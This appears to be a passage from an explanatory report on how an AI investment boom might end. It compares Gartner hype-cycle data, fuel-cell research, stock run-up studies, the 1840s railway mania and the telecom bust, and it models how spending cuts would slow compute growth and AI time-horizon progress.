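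The figure of six in ten probably overstates permanent failure, because any such count has a cutoff date and some technologies recover later. Speech recognition, for example, would have looked like a failure for years. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that little definitive can be said, because the data are "vibe-based". Gartner's analysts decide where a technology belongs on the hype cycle, so a count based on their decisions includes any mistakes they make.

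None of these counts measures how fast enthusiasm falls. Gartner draws the trough at the same depth for every technology, so one whose press coverage fell by 80% in a year and one whose coverage fell by 10% a year for a decade could both have passed through it. The counts can therefore be used to estimate how often enthusiasm fails to return, but not how often it collapses rather than fades. The closest thing to a measured slow fade is Haigh's count of book mentions of AI, which is a single case.

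It is also unclear how well a base rate drawn from Gartner's lists applies to AI, because people disagree about which technologies to compare it with. The commentator Noah Smith told The Economist that he expects a giant build-out, a huge bust when people find they don't know how to use AI productively, and then a slow revival. Judging by the count, about one technology in five takes that path. But the lists include technologies as obscure as emergent computing, and Smith could fairly answer that railways and the internet, which did take that path, are better comparisons for something this expensive. His opponents could point to solar power and cloud computing, which also needed a great deal of equipment and, on The Economist's reading, had no bust.

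### Does research stop when the press loses interest?

Stationary fuel cells, which make electricity and heat for buildings, help show what happens to a technology when attention to it falls. *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) presents early results from a Swiss project on these fuel cells. It compares coverage in newspapers and trade magazines in German-speaking Europe from 1993 to 2006 with scientific publications, conferences, company projects and public funding over much of the same period.

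Excitement about fuel cells peaked in 2001, when the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of Germany's main newspapers, ran 120 articles on them. By comparison, it ran 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Coverage then fell, and people pushed back their estimates of when fuel-cell products would reach the market.

Most of the companies carried on. Konrad and Ruef listed ten industrial projects that had been active in Germany, and by 2006 they had news of all but two. One-off conferences peaked a year after newspaper coverage did and then became somewhat less frequent, but regular conference series continued. Public funding grew, as the European Union set aside an extra €2.8 billion for hydrogen and fuel cells for 2005 to 2015.

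Konrad and Ruef offer two reasons. People expected less of the product but kept their faith in its purpose, since they still wanted to protect the climate and secure the energy supply. The boom had also created research networks, associations and public funding schemes, which survived after newspaper coverage fell. In terms of the two-curve model, the wave of expectation had collapsed, but the work that might one day bring the technology to maturity continued.

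This is good evidence that attention can fall without a drop in research. It is weaker evidence about progress, because a company can run field tests for years without getting closer to a product that people will buy. Konrad and Ruef also knew that in other cases disappointment had led to deep cuts in research.

*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* compares how organisations reacted, and reports changes in both the pace and the direction of innovation. An organisation's reaction depended on how well the technology fitted its strategy, how much the organisation relied on outside approval, and what role it played in the field. By that reasoning, an AI start-up that must raise money from investors every year should react more strongly to a change of mood than a cloud company with large profits from other products.

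Bakker and Budde's *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* describes a harsher outcome for hydrogen technology more broadly. After ten years of hype, researchers struggled to get funding, especially from private sources, and felt they were suffering for their own earlier promises. This fits the fuel-cell case if public programmes kept the research going while private investors grew more cautious. AI has less of that protection because most of its funding is private.

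Companies are more tempted to overpromise about some technologies than others. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of hybrid and fuel-cell cars, links this difference to infrastructure. Hybrids use ordinary petrol stations, but fuel-cell cars are useless until somebody builds hydrogen stations, so their makers have a strong incentive to raise expectations. AI companies that need others to finance data centres and power plants have a similar incentive. If they have exaggerated as a result, part of any fall in expectations would only correct the exaggeration and would be little evidence about the technology itself.

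### Where the charts place generative AI

Gartner first put generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, on its chart of emerging technologies in 2020. In a June 2024 report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, Gartner said that generative AI was past its peak and that investment in AI had reached a new high. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports that Gartner's yearly chart that August showed the technology heading down into the trough. This was a year before the talk of an AI winter in August 2025.

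The Economist reported other signs of cooling at the time: shares in Western AI companies had fallen 10% in a month, and the proportion of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. Both falls were small, and neither was the start of a crash in AI spending.

Two years later, Gartner placed generative AI "clearly" in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. In the same forecast, Gartner expected worldwide AI spending to rise from about $1.8 trillion to $2.7 trillion in 2026, and spending on generative AI models to grow by 117%. The trough is usually described as including a fall in investment, so by Gartner's own numbers, either generative AI was not in the trough or a technology can be there without investors leaving.

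Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock partly attributes this to companies buying fewer large transformation projects and more small ones that use AI features in software they already had. Disappointed customers can therefore keep paying for AI. These customers also don't order most of the hardware. Cloud companies buy chips to meet the demand they expect in later years, so they can keep buying while their customers are dissatisfied. However, Gartner's figures are forecasts that cover many kinds of equipment and services, so they are weaker evidence than company accounts.

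The positions also depend on what Gartner counts as a technology. ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (2026) describes a chart of 31 cloud and AI technologies that Gartner's Japanese office published on 28 September 2026. Frontier AI (the most advanced models), AI agents and physical AI, such as robots, were at the peak of expectations. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, had already passed the peak. Yet the leading frontier models are themselves generative AI, so the same product can be at the peak under one name and in the trough under another.

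A technology's position on the curve also doesn't reliably reflect how many people use it. ServerNews' *Gartner*, a Russian report relaying an account in The Register, covers a separate Gartner chart of 30 generative AI technologies. Gartner put none of them on the plateau of productivity, although it judged that applications such as coding assistants had already reached more than half of their target market.

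Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published drawings of AI's summers and winters and converted each to a common scale, with its highest point at +10 and its lowest at −10. The combined picture shows a long cold spell from 1995 to 2010. But the method measures only how other people had drawn the history, not money or press coverage. It also can't distinguish a soft winter from a crash, because a drawing with a gentle dip and one with a total collapse both score −10 at their lowest point.

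They suggest, more helpfully, that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own curve, rather than one technology with a single curve. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have already been through the cycle more than once. A 1996 survey of the field warned companies that failing to invest in agents might be commercial suicide, and three years later its author conceded that expectations had been too high. In 2026 agents are at the top of the curve again.

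If waves of enthusiasm for different kinds of AI peak at different times, one can rise while another falls steeply, and attention to AI as a whole fades slowly or not at all. This may have happened since 2024, with enthusiasm for agents replacing what chatbots had lost. But on Gartner's Japanese chart, frontier models, agents and physical AI were at the peak together, and agents and robots increasingly run on the same models. Disappointment with the models would probably hit all three at once, with no other wave of similar size to offset the fall.

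## How did earlier investment booms in new technology end?

Share prices and company accounts are better evidence of how fast a boom ends than Gartner's charts are. Economists have used share prices from many booms to estimate how often a steep rise in an industry's shares leads to a steep fall. Historians have also traced spending and use year by year in a few famous booms, and the two followed very different paths.

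### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on market prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this using the share returns of American industries from 1926 to 2014. They defined a run-up as a return of at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point within the next two years.

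"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 stock price run-ups in US industries, of which 21 ended in a crash. It then repeated the analysis on industry sectors in other countries from 1985 onwards.

| Return over the past two years | Share of US industries that then crashed | Share of foreign sectors that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
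| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Most of the American crashes were sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month. Yet selling as soon as the run-up appeared would not have reliably made money. The average return over the two years after a run-up was about zero, because the 19 industries that escaped a crash gained 46% on average. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Even the industries that did crash rose another 30% on average beforehand, and took about half a year to reach their peak.

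Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups that ended badly tended to be more abrupt, with rising volatility, more new share issues and larger gains among young companies than old ones. Rapid sales growth did not distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that did not, though it had some predictive value abroad. This weakens the common argument that AI companies' shares should be safe because their revenue is growing fast.

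Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied whole national stock markets since 1900 and reached a more reassuring conclusion. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled in a single year. Only three halved the following year: Argentina in the 1970s, Austria in the 1920s and Poland in the 1990s. Five years after the doubling, 15% stood at less than half their boom level, while more than a quarter had doubled again. He also found 460 cases in which a market doubled over three years. About 10% of those had halved five years later, compared with 6% of markets in general.

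Much of the gap between the two results comes from definitions. Suppose an index doubles to 200, rises to 320, then falls to 140 and stays there. Greenwood and colleagues would record this 56% fall from the peak as a crash if it happened within their two years. Goetzmann would not, because 140 is more than half of 200. His markets also include many companies unrelated to the boom. The industry figures seem the better guide for AI shares, although their threshold for a crash is a 40% fall, compared with 50% elsewhere in this reference.

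The samples are small. Twelve of the 15 largest American run-ups crashed, which gives the 80% in the table. If the cases were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 55% to 93% for that figure, and from about 38% to 67% for the 21 crashes in 40 run-ups. The true uncertainty is wider because the cases are not independent. Four of the 40 came from the boom of the late 1920s (cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities), and another four came from the dot-com boom. Greenwood and colleagues also call their cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

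An industry whose shares have doubled relative to the market in two years therefore seems to have roughly an even chance of a severe fall in share price soon afterwards. We cannot infer from this whether the industry's spending will fall or its customers will leave.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for Britain's railways, as they do for most AI development now. The first modern passenger line opened in 1830, and companies built about sixty more over the next decade. Cheap credit, good harvests and lower fares then brought a surge in traffic, and investors rushed to finance new lines. At the peak in 1847, railway building took 7.3% of Britain's national income.

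Railway share prices fell more slowly after the mania of the 1840s than its reputation suggests. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) built a weekly index of the established railways, which started at 1,000 in January 1843 and peaked at 1,717 on 8 August 1845. The index fell 18% by the end of November, held steady through 1846, and then declined gradually from January 1847, reaching 734 at the end of 1850. Another index, quoted in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

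The 64% fall was ruinous, but by the two-year rule it was probably a long contraction rather than a crash. After the first 18%, the remaining loss was spread over about three years, and at an even pace it would come to a little over 40% in any two of them. One bad stretch could still have pushed the two-year loss past the threshold for a crash.

Spending did crash, but later. The table uses the yearly figures in Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

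| Year | Capital spending, £ million | Miles open | Revenue, £ million | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 6,890 | 14.4 | 2,090 |

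Capital spending on British railways more than tripled in the two years after share prices peaked. It then fell 60% between 1848 and 1850 and levelled off at around £10 million a year, still twice its 1844 level. The network kept growing throughout, and most of the new railways opened during the worst years of the bust. Revenue rose every year.

Railway investors lost money despite the growing traffic because the lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had typically promised to build for about £20,000 a mile and earn revenue of about £2,000 a mile, or 10% of the cost, before running expenses. Actual costs were 50% to 100% higher, and many new lines earned only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. That puts their revenue at 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before paying for coal and staff. The East Anglian Railway planned to spend £8,786 a mile on construction and spent £18,342.

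New lines also took business from old ones. Campbell reports that on the ten largest railways, receipts rose 44% between 1847 and 1850 while mileage rose 110%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. Similarly, even if AI use grows quickly, the return on each data centre can fall if companies add capacity faster than customers increase their spending.

Borrowing made the decline harder on investors. According to the website *Railway Mania*, investors could buy shares in instalments, so a small deposit committed them to paying much more later. When the companies asked for the rest, many investors could not pay, and promoters abandoned many schemes. Payments fell due as construction went ahead, so people had to find money in 1847 for investments they had made in 1845.

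### Were the railway investors foolish?

Odlyzko thinks reliable figures on the demand for transport were available in the 1840s and showed that traffic could not support so many railway lines, but investors ignored them for several years. He traces part of the mistake to an earlier boom in the 1830s. People had written that boom off as a disaster, but it later paid well, so investors in the 1840s had learned to distrust warnings.

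Campbell judges the investors less harshly. He compared railway shares with those of banks, insurers, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but in none of them once he accounted for how dividends grew over the next few years. Investors forecast the near future quite well but the more distant future badly, and they priced the shares sensibly given those forecasts.

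Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested daily prices and found little support for another explanation, that prices fell because railways were succeeding. Under this explanation, a new technology's failure would at first hurt only its own investors. As the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, its risks spread to everyone, and investors demand a higher return, which lowers the price. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, they concluded from investor records that very few buyers were naive, and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

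The two explanations imply different warning signs for AI. If Odlyzko is right, figures available in 2026 should already rule out the expected demand. If Campbell is right, current figures will look fine until shortly before the boom ends, because they support the price as long as investors don't look beyond next year. Campbell has better evidence on how investors priced shares relative to one another. That evidence doesn't refute Odlyzko's point that the long-run demand estimates were poor, since Campbell accepts that investors failed to see far ahead.

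### American telecoms and the internet

The closest modern precedent for the AI build-out is the boom in American telecommunications. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of a "dramatic" bust to 2000. It attributes both to changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate.

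The worst forecasts were of internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, then one of the largest American carriers, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three. Traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, which gives an eightfold rise in three years. That was still very fast growth, and it never stopped, but a network built for the executives' figure would have been almost empty.

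Share prices collapsed first and fastest. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and fell by more than half within thirteen months, which is quick enough to call a crash. By October 2002 it had lost 78%. Jobs held up for longer: American telecom employment grew 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, according to *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006), and began to fall only after that, a year after the Nasdaq peaked.

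Odlyzko estimates that America's new long-distance fibre networks and the third-generation licences that European mobile operators bought each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros. He reckons that, relative to the size of the economy, the railway boom was more than ten times larger than the internet boom.

How much of the fibre was surplus is less clear than people usually assume. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on one another's routes. Two companies that had each built half of a national network could trade rights and both advertise a complete one, which made the total look twice as large. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the miles that carriers owned from the miles they shared, and finds excess in the swaps and leases but no sign of it in the physical building. Route miles are an incomplete measure, though, because a single route can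 hold many strands of fibre and engineers were rapidly increasing how much each strand could carry. There could have been too much capacity even if every route was needed.

Telecom carriers that had borrowed against expected traffic could not repay their loans. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Some observers had thought the worst was over. In February 2002, *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the downturn as a normal shakeout of weak companies that could lead to a revitalised industry built on broadband. Broadband did spread, but an investor who bought WorldCom shares when the article appeared would have lost nearly all their money by July.

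### The two busts side by side

The table puts the main lines together. "None" in the column for the low means that the quantity kept rising through the bust.

| Boom and quantity | Peak | Low | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways: share prices | Summer 1845 | End of 1849 | 64% |
| Railways: new miles authorised by Parliament | 1846 | 1850 | Over 99% |
| Railways: capital spending | 1847 | 1852 | 78% |
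| Railways: borrowing through part-paid shares | Autumn 1845, when promotion peaked | Investors defaulted as payments fell due | No reliable total |
| Railways: total revenue | None | None | Rose every year |
| Telecoms: share prices (Nasdaq Composite) | March 2000 | October 2002 | 78% |
| Telecoms: capital spending | 2000 | About 2003 | Steep; the estimate depends on what is counted |
| Telecoms: borrowing | About 2000 | WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest failure | No reliable total |
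| Telecoms: internet traffic | None | None | Roughly doubled every year |

In both the railway and telecom booms, at least for the measures with reliable dates, share prices began to fall before spending or jobs did, and use never fell. Telecom shares collapsed in about two and a half years, while railway shares took more than four. Railway spending peaked two years after railway shares did. Neither boom's end was simply soft or sudden, because in each at least one measure crashed while another was barely affected.

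In the railway boom of the 1840s, approvals for new lines fell before spending did. Parliament approved 2,700 miles of railway in 1845, 4,538 in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850. Spending reached a record in 1847, even though new approvals fell 70% that year. Orders and signed contracts play the same role today, so in a slowdown they should fall well before capital expenditure does.

Two famous busts are a biased sample because historians study them for being spectacular. They have written much less about many of the 19 run-ups in the American sample that did not crash, and would be even less likely to write about a boom that faded gently.

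### A quieter decline

In Britain's earlier railway boom, by contrast, promoters launched a wave of new lines in 1836, and a financial panic brought share prices down in 1837. But construction spending kept rising, from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11.0 million in 1839. It then fell to £9.7 million in 1840, £6.5 million in 1841, £5.4 million in 1842 and £4.8 million in 1843.

Railway investment fell by 56%, but this took four years, and the fall was never more than 44% in any two years, so it counts as a long contraction. It was also much less specific to railways than the later bust. Britain was in a depression, and total investment fell from £56 million to £27 million over the same years, so the railways' share slipped only from 20% to 18%. After 1847, their share fell from 50% to 18% within five years.

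Shares in the railway lines that survived the 1830s recovered, and investors eventually earned more than they could have made elsewhere. Odlyzko believes this was the only large mania that people later decided had collapsed too early. As with a fall in press attention, it was hard to tell in the early years of the decline how it would end, but traffic later proved large enough to pay for the lines.

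The case also shows how a soft landing can lead to a hard one. Investors who had panicked in 1837 and regretted it were more willing to hold on in 1846. Similarly, AI investors who sold during an earlier scare and then watched prices double would probably be slower to sell the next time, even if selling was the right choice.

### Why building and use outlast prices

Share prices can change as soon as investors' expectations do. According to an 1845 investment pamphlet that Campbell quotes, if ordinary investments paid 4%, a railway share paying £6 a year was worth £150 and one paying £10 was worth £250. An investor who lowered his dividend forecast from £10 to £6 would therefore cut the price he was willing to pay by 40%, even if passenger numbers had not changed.

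Building adjusts slowly, partly because projects take years. After Parliament approved a railway, the company needed roughly a year to start work and several more to finish. The record spending of 1847 resulted from approvals granted in 1845 and 1846, when investors were still optimistic. A data centre takes less time to build than a railway, but companies order chips and power connections well ahead, so spending would still take some time to respond to a change in mood.

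Another reason is that money already spent doesn't count when deciding whether to continue. Suppose a line will cost £30,000 a mile, the company has spent £20,000 of it, and the finished line will earn £600 a year after running costs. The return on the full cost is 2%, which is worse than the 3% that British government debt paid. But the return on the remaining £10,000 is 6%, better than the 5% that investors then thought normal for shares. The company should therefore finish the line, even though it was not worth starting. Odlyzko writes that this is why railway shareholders kept paying in 1850, though without enthusiasm.

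A bankrupt railway or fibre network is still worth running as long as customers pay more than the running costs. Its new owner may have bought it for a fraction of what it cost to build, and can then charge customers less than the old owner could afford to. The former shareholders and lenders bear the losses.

Lower prices then bring in more users. British railways cut their fares in the early 1840s, and between 1843 and 1846 third-class traffic on the ten largest lines grew 187%, while total passenger receipts grew 41%. Many of the new passengers had presumably been too poor to travel by rail before. A glut also tends to increase use by lowering prices. If computing became cheaper after an AI bust, use could grow even as the companies that had bought the chips lost money.

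### Do chips spoil the comparison?

Sceptics have a serious objection to these comparisons. Railway track and glass fibre last for decades, so they were still usable when demand caught up, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. On this view, a bust in AI would leave obsolete machines rather than cheap infrastructure for later users to build on.

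People disagree about how long a chip keeps its value. The largest cloud companies have generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Critics think two or three years would be more realistic, given how often better chips come out. If the critics are right, the companies' reported profits are too high, but what happens to the stock of working machines matters more for a slowdown.

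In the first section's invented example, purchases of computing capacity were 100, 200 and 400, then crashed to 180, and owners retired no chips. The table shows how total capacity depends on how long the equipment lasts if purchases stay at 180.

| Lifetime of the equipment | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wears out | 700 | 880 | 1,060 | 1,240 | 1,420 | 1,600 |
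| Five years | 700 | 880 | 1,060 | 1,140 | 1,120 | 900 |
| Three years | 700 | 780 | 760 | 540 | 540 | 540 |

If equipment never wears out, which is roughly true of railway track, capacity grows as long as anyone keeps buying. If chips last five years, capacity keeps growing for three years after purchases crash, then falls by about a fifth. If they last three years, it grows for one year and is 31% below its peak two years after that. The sceptics are therefore right that a bust would eventually reduce AI capacity, which did not happen with the railways. Even in the harshest case, though, capacity contracts rather than crashes, and most of the contraction comes two years late.

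The table is too gloomy in one respect, because it assumes that the capacity bought each year stays at 180. If spending stayed flat but bought 30% more computing each year, three-year chips would give a capacity of 814 in year 5, 718 in year 6 and 934 in year 7, a dip of 12% lasting one year. The improvement that makes old chips obsolete also makes them cheaper to replace. This helps only if someone is still willing to spend the 180.

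A bust also affects how long chips stay in use. An owner retires an old chip when it no longer covers its electricity and upkeep, or when a better chip could use the same space and power more profitably. During a boom, power connections are scarce, so owners have good reason to replace working chips. After a bust, fewer new chips would need the space, which should keep old ones in use longer. But a bust would also lower the price of computing, and owners will switch off even a new chip if it earns too little to pay for its power. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

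Much of the money spent on AI goes into buildings, cooling and connections to the electricity grid, which last much longer than the servers. A company that buys a failed data centre cheaply can fill it with new machines. Fibre was similar, because a cable is useless without electronic equipment at each end, which ages much like a computer. The comparison with fibre is therefore stronger than the objection implies, although chips probably take a larger share of AI budgets than electronics did of the cost of a long-distance network.

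Short lifetimes also affect spending, making it recover faster. Suppose owners in the invented example decide after year 3 only to keep capacity at 700. If the equipment lasts for decades, they need to buy nothing for years, and the industry that makes it has no customers. With five-year chips, they buy nothing in years 4 and 5, then 100, 200 and 400 in years 6, 7 and 8 as the boom purchases wear out. With three-year chips, they buy 100 in year 4, 200 in year 5 and 400 in year 6, so purchases return to their old peak within three years of the crash.

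Equipment purchases crash if buyers merely decide to stop expanding, however long the equipment lasts. The crash hurts a chip maker more than a cloud company, because the cloud company's machines still bring in revenue. But unlike a railway builder in 1850, whose country already had its track, a chip maker would have old customers who needed new chips within a few years, provided they still had the money and the demand.

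## If AI spending slows, how quickly does AI progress slow?

A company that stops buying chips still has the ones it bought last year. Annual capital expenditure adds to the stock of installed compute, and researchers train models with that stock. Spending can therefore halve without halving the computing power they use. How much progress slows depends on what happens to the stock and on how strongly model improvement depends on its growth.

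### Installed compute after a spending cut

The flow feeds the stock like this:

$$\text{compute this year} = (1 - \text{share retired}) \times \text{compute last year} + \text{purchases}$$

Suppose owners started last year with 100 units of compute, retired 15% of them, and bought 120 more. They now have 205 units, an increase of 105%. If they retire 15% again, about 174 of those units will still be running next year, whatever happens to spending.

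| Purchases from now on | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 120 | 294 (+44%) | 370 (+26%) | 435 (+17%) |
| Halved to 60 | 234 (+14%) | 259 (+11%) | 280 (+8%) |
| None | 174 (−15%) | 148 (−15%) | 126 (−15%) |

If purchases halved, which counts as a crash, installed compute would still rise towards a ceiling of 400 units. It would shrink only if purchases fell by more than 74%, to below the 31 units that owners retire. Even with no purchases, installed compute would take more than four years to halve.

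Growth in the stock falls from 105% to 14% in a single year. If purchases in the example had instead grown 2.5-fold, the yearly growth rate for chip sales on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, they would have reached 300 and the stock would have reached 474. A laboratory that had planned for its share of 474 units but got its share of 234 would have about half the computing power it expected, though still more than it had before.

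The fixed 15% is a simplification. If chips instead wear out after a set number of years, as in the earlier comparison with railway track, losses would probably be smaller at first and larger later.

Cloud companies own most of the existing machines, and many AI developers rent from them. A developer that runs out of money can lose access within months, while the machines keep running for other customers. Owners may also earn more by using the machines to answer customers' questions than by training new models. So although there is a limit to how fast the world's AI capacity can fall, any one laboratory's access, or the share of capacity used for research, could fall faster.

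### From computing power to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They start from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the computing power used to train a model, and $A$ is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. The second equation describes how researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power $E$. If $\beta$ is positive, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

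If experiments grow at a steady rate, the growth of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth of $E$. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a laboratory's research computing. With $g$ for a growth rate, the result is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{C+E}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research computing. If research computing grew half as fast, a horizon that doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, would double every fourteen.

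They applied this to OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget, as reported in the press in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a model would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with slower budget growth it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown begins.

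The formula describes steady growth, so it is a poor guide to the first year or two after a shock. The two starting equations can be used for that period. The table applies them to a model with a horizon of 16 hours and algorithms that had been improving 3.5-fold a year, the estimate of Whitfill and colleagues. It also uses their $\gamma$ of 0.454 and the 0.95 they quote for $\lambda/\beta$. They give no separate figure for $\beta$, so the table assumes 1. In the third row, training runs start with a tenth of research computing, a share Whitfill and colleagues use in one variant, and the whole cut comes out of experiments.

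| Research computing | Horizon after 1 year, hours | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 52 | 172 | 565 |
| Stops growing | 23 | 28 | 32 |
| Halves, all of it from experiments | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Halves, shared in proportion | 15 | 17 | 19 |

When research computing stops growing, the horizon still lengthens by 45% in the first year, compared with 228% before, because researchers keep running experiments and each one can still improve the next model. Progress stops at once only in the bottom row, where each new training run has half the computing power of the last. New models are then worse than the old record for about eighteen months, until better algorithms make up the difference. A laboratory could avoid this by protecting its training runs, as in the row above.

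The inputs are very uncertain, so these figures are only illustrations. The 95% interval for the rate of algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. The estimate of $\gamma$ comes from just two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted them well over four orders of magnitude of computing power, though the trend flattened at the top.

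That flattening matters because, if $\gamma$ falls as models grow, extra computing power yields less progress and a slowdown causes a longer delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for a falling $\gamma$, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of computing power cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

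Their model leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which led to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons* chart, gives a milder forecast. It says that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that greater investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

### Limits on computing power other than money

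Computing power could grow more slowly even if investors stayed enthusiastic. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that this will happen because bigger projects take longer to complete.

| Investment | What it requires | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 |
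| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

Few investors will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Investors prefer to fund one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so each delay also postpones the next decision. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

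They admit that builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. The effect could also be half as large as they estimate, and a laboratory could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by taking chips from experiments. Epoch's count of chip sales shows no further slowdown since 2024, but that count is worldwide, while their forecast was for single companies at scales that few have reached.

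Lead times also delay the effect of a spending cut, as they did on the railways. If a company cancels a chip factory, the capacity shortage appears four or five years later, when demand may have recovered.

Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worth the wait, and the trend reaches that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs accounted for about a third of past growth in training compute, so once runs stop getting longer, companies would need to add chips faster to keep up the old pace.

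Local politics is another constraint. Opposition from residents forced the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from The Economist quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, however, describes how the growth could last. The largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the computing power of those in 2025 and need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue at the AI laboratories was tripling every year, and at that rate it would also reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Enough data and electricity look difficult but possible to obtain. The case depends heavily on revenue, since a company whose sales stopped tripling would have trouble justifying the next round of investment.

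### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, thinks that money already buys less progress than it used to. Developers had stopped greatly expanding pretraining, the first and formerly largest stage of training, and turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord found that reinforcement learning scales poorly. Most of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, and only a little from better answers at a given length.

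Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas training costs money only once. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord adds that the cost of having an agent do longer tasks may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks. He told readers that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, more than in 2026, so the record scores of November 2026 are not yet evidence against his forecast.

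If Ord is right about where the gains come from, a spending cut would affect capability in a way that charts of record scores don't show. The best model would still exist, but customers with smaller budgets would run it for less time on each problem and get worse results.

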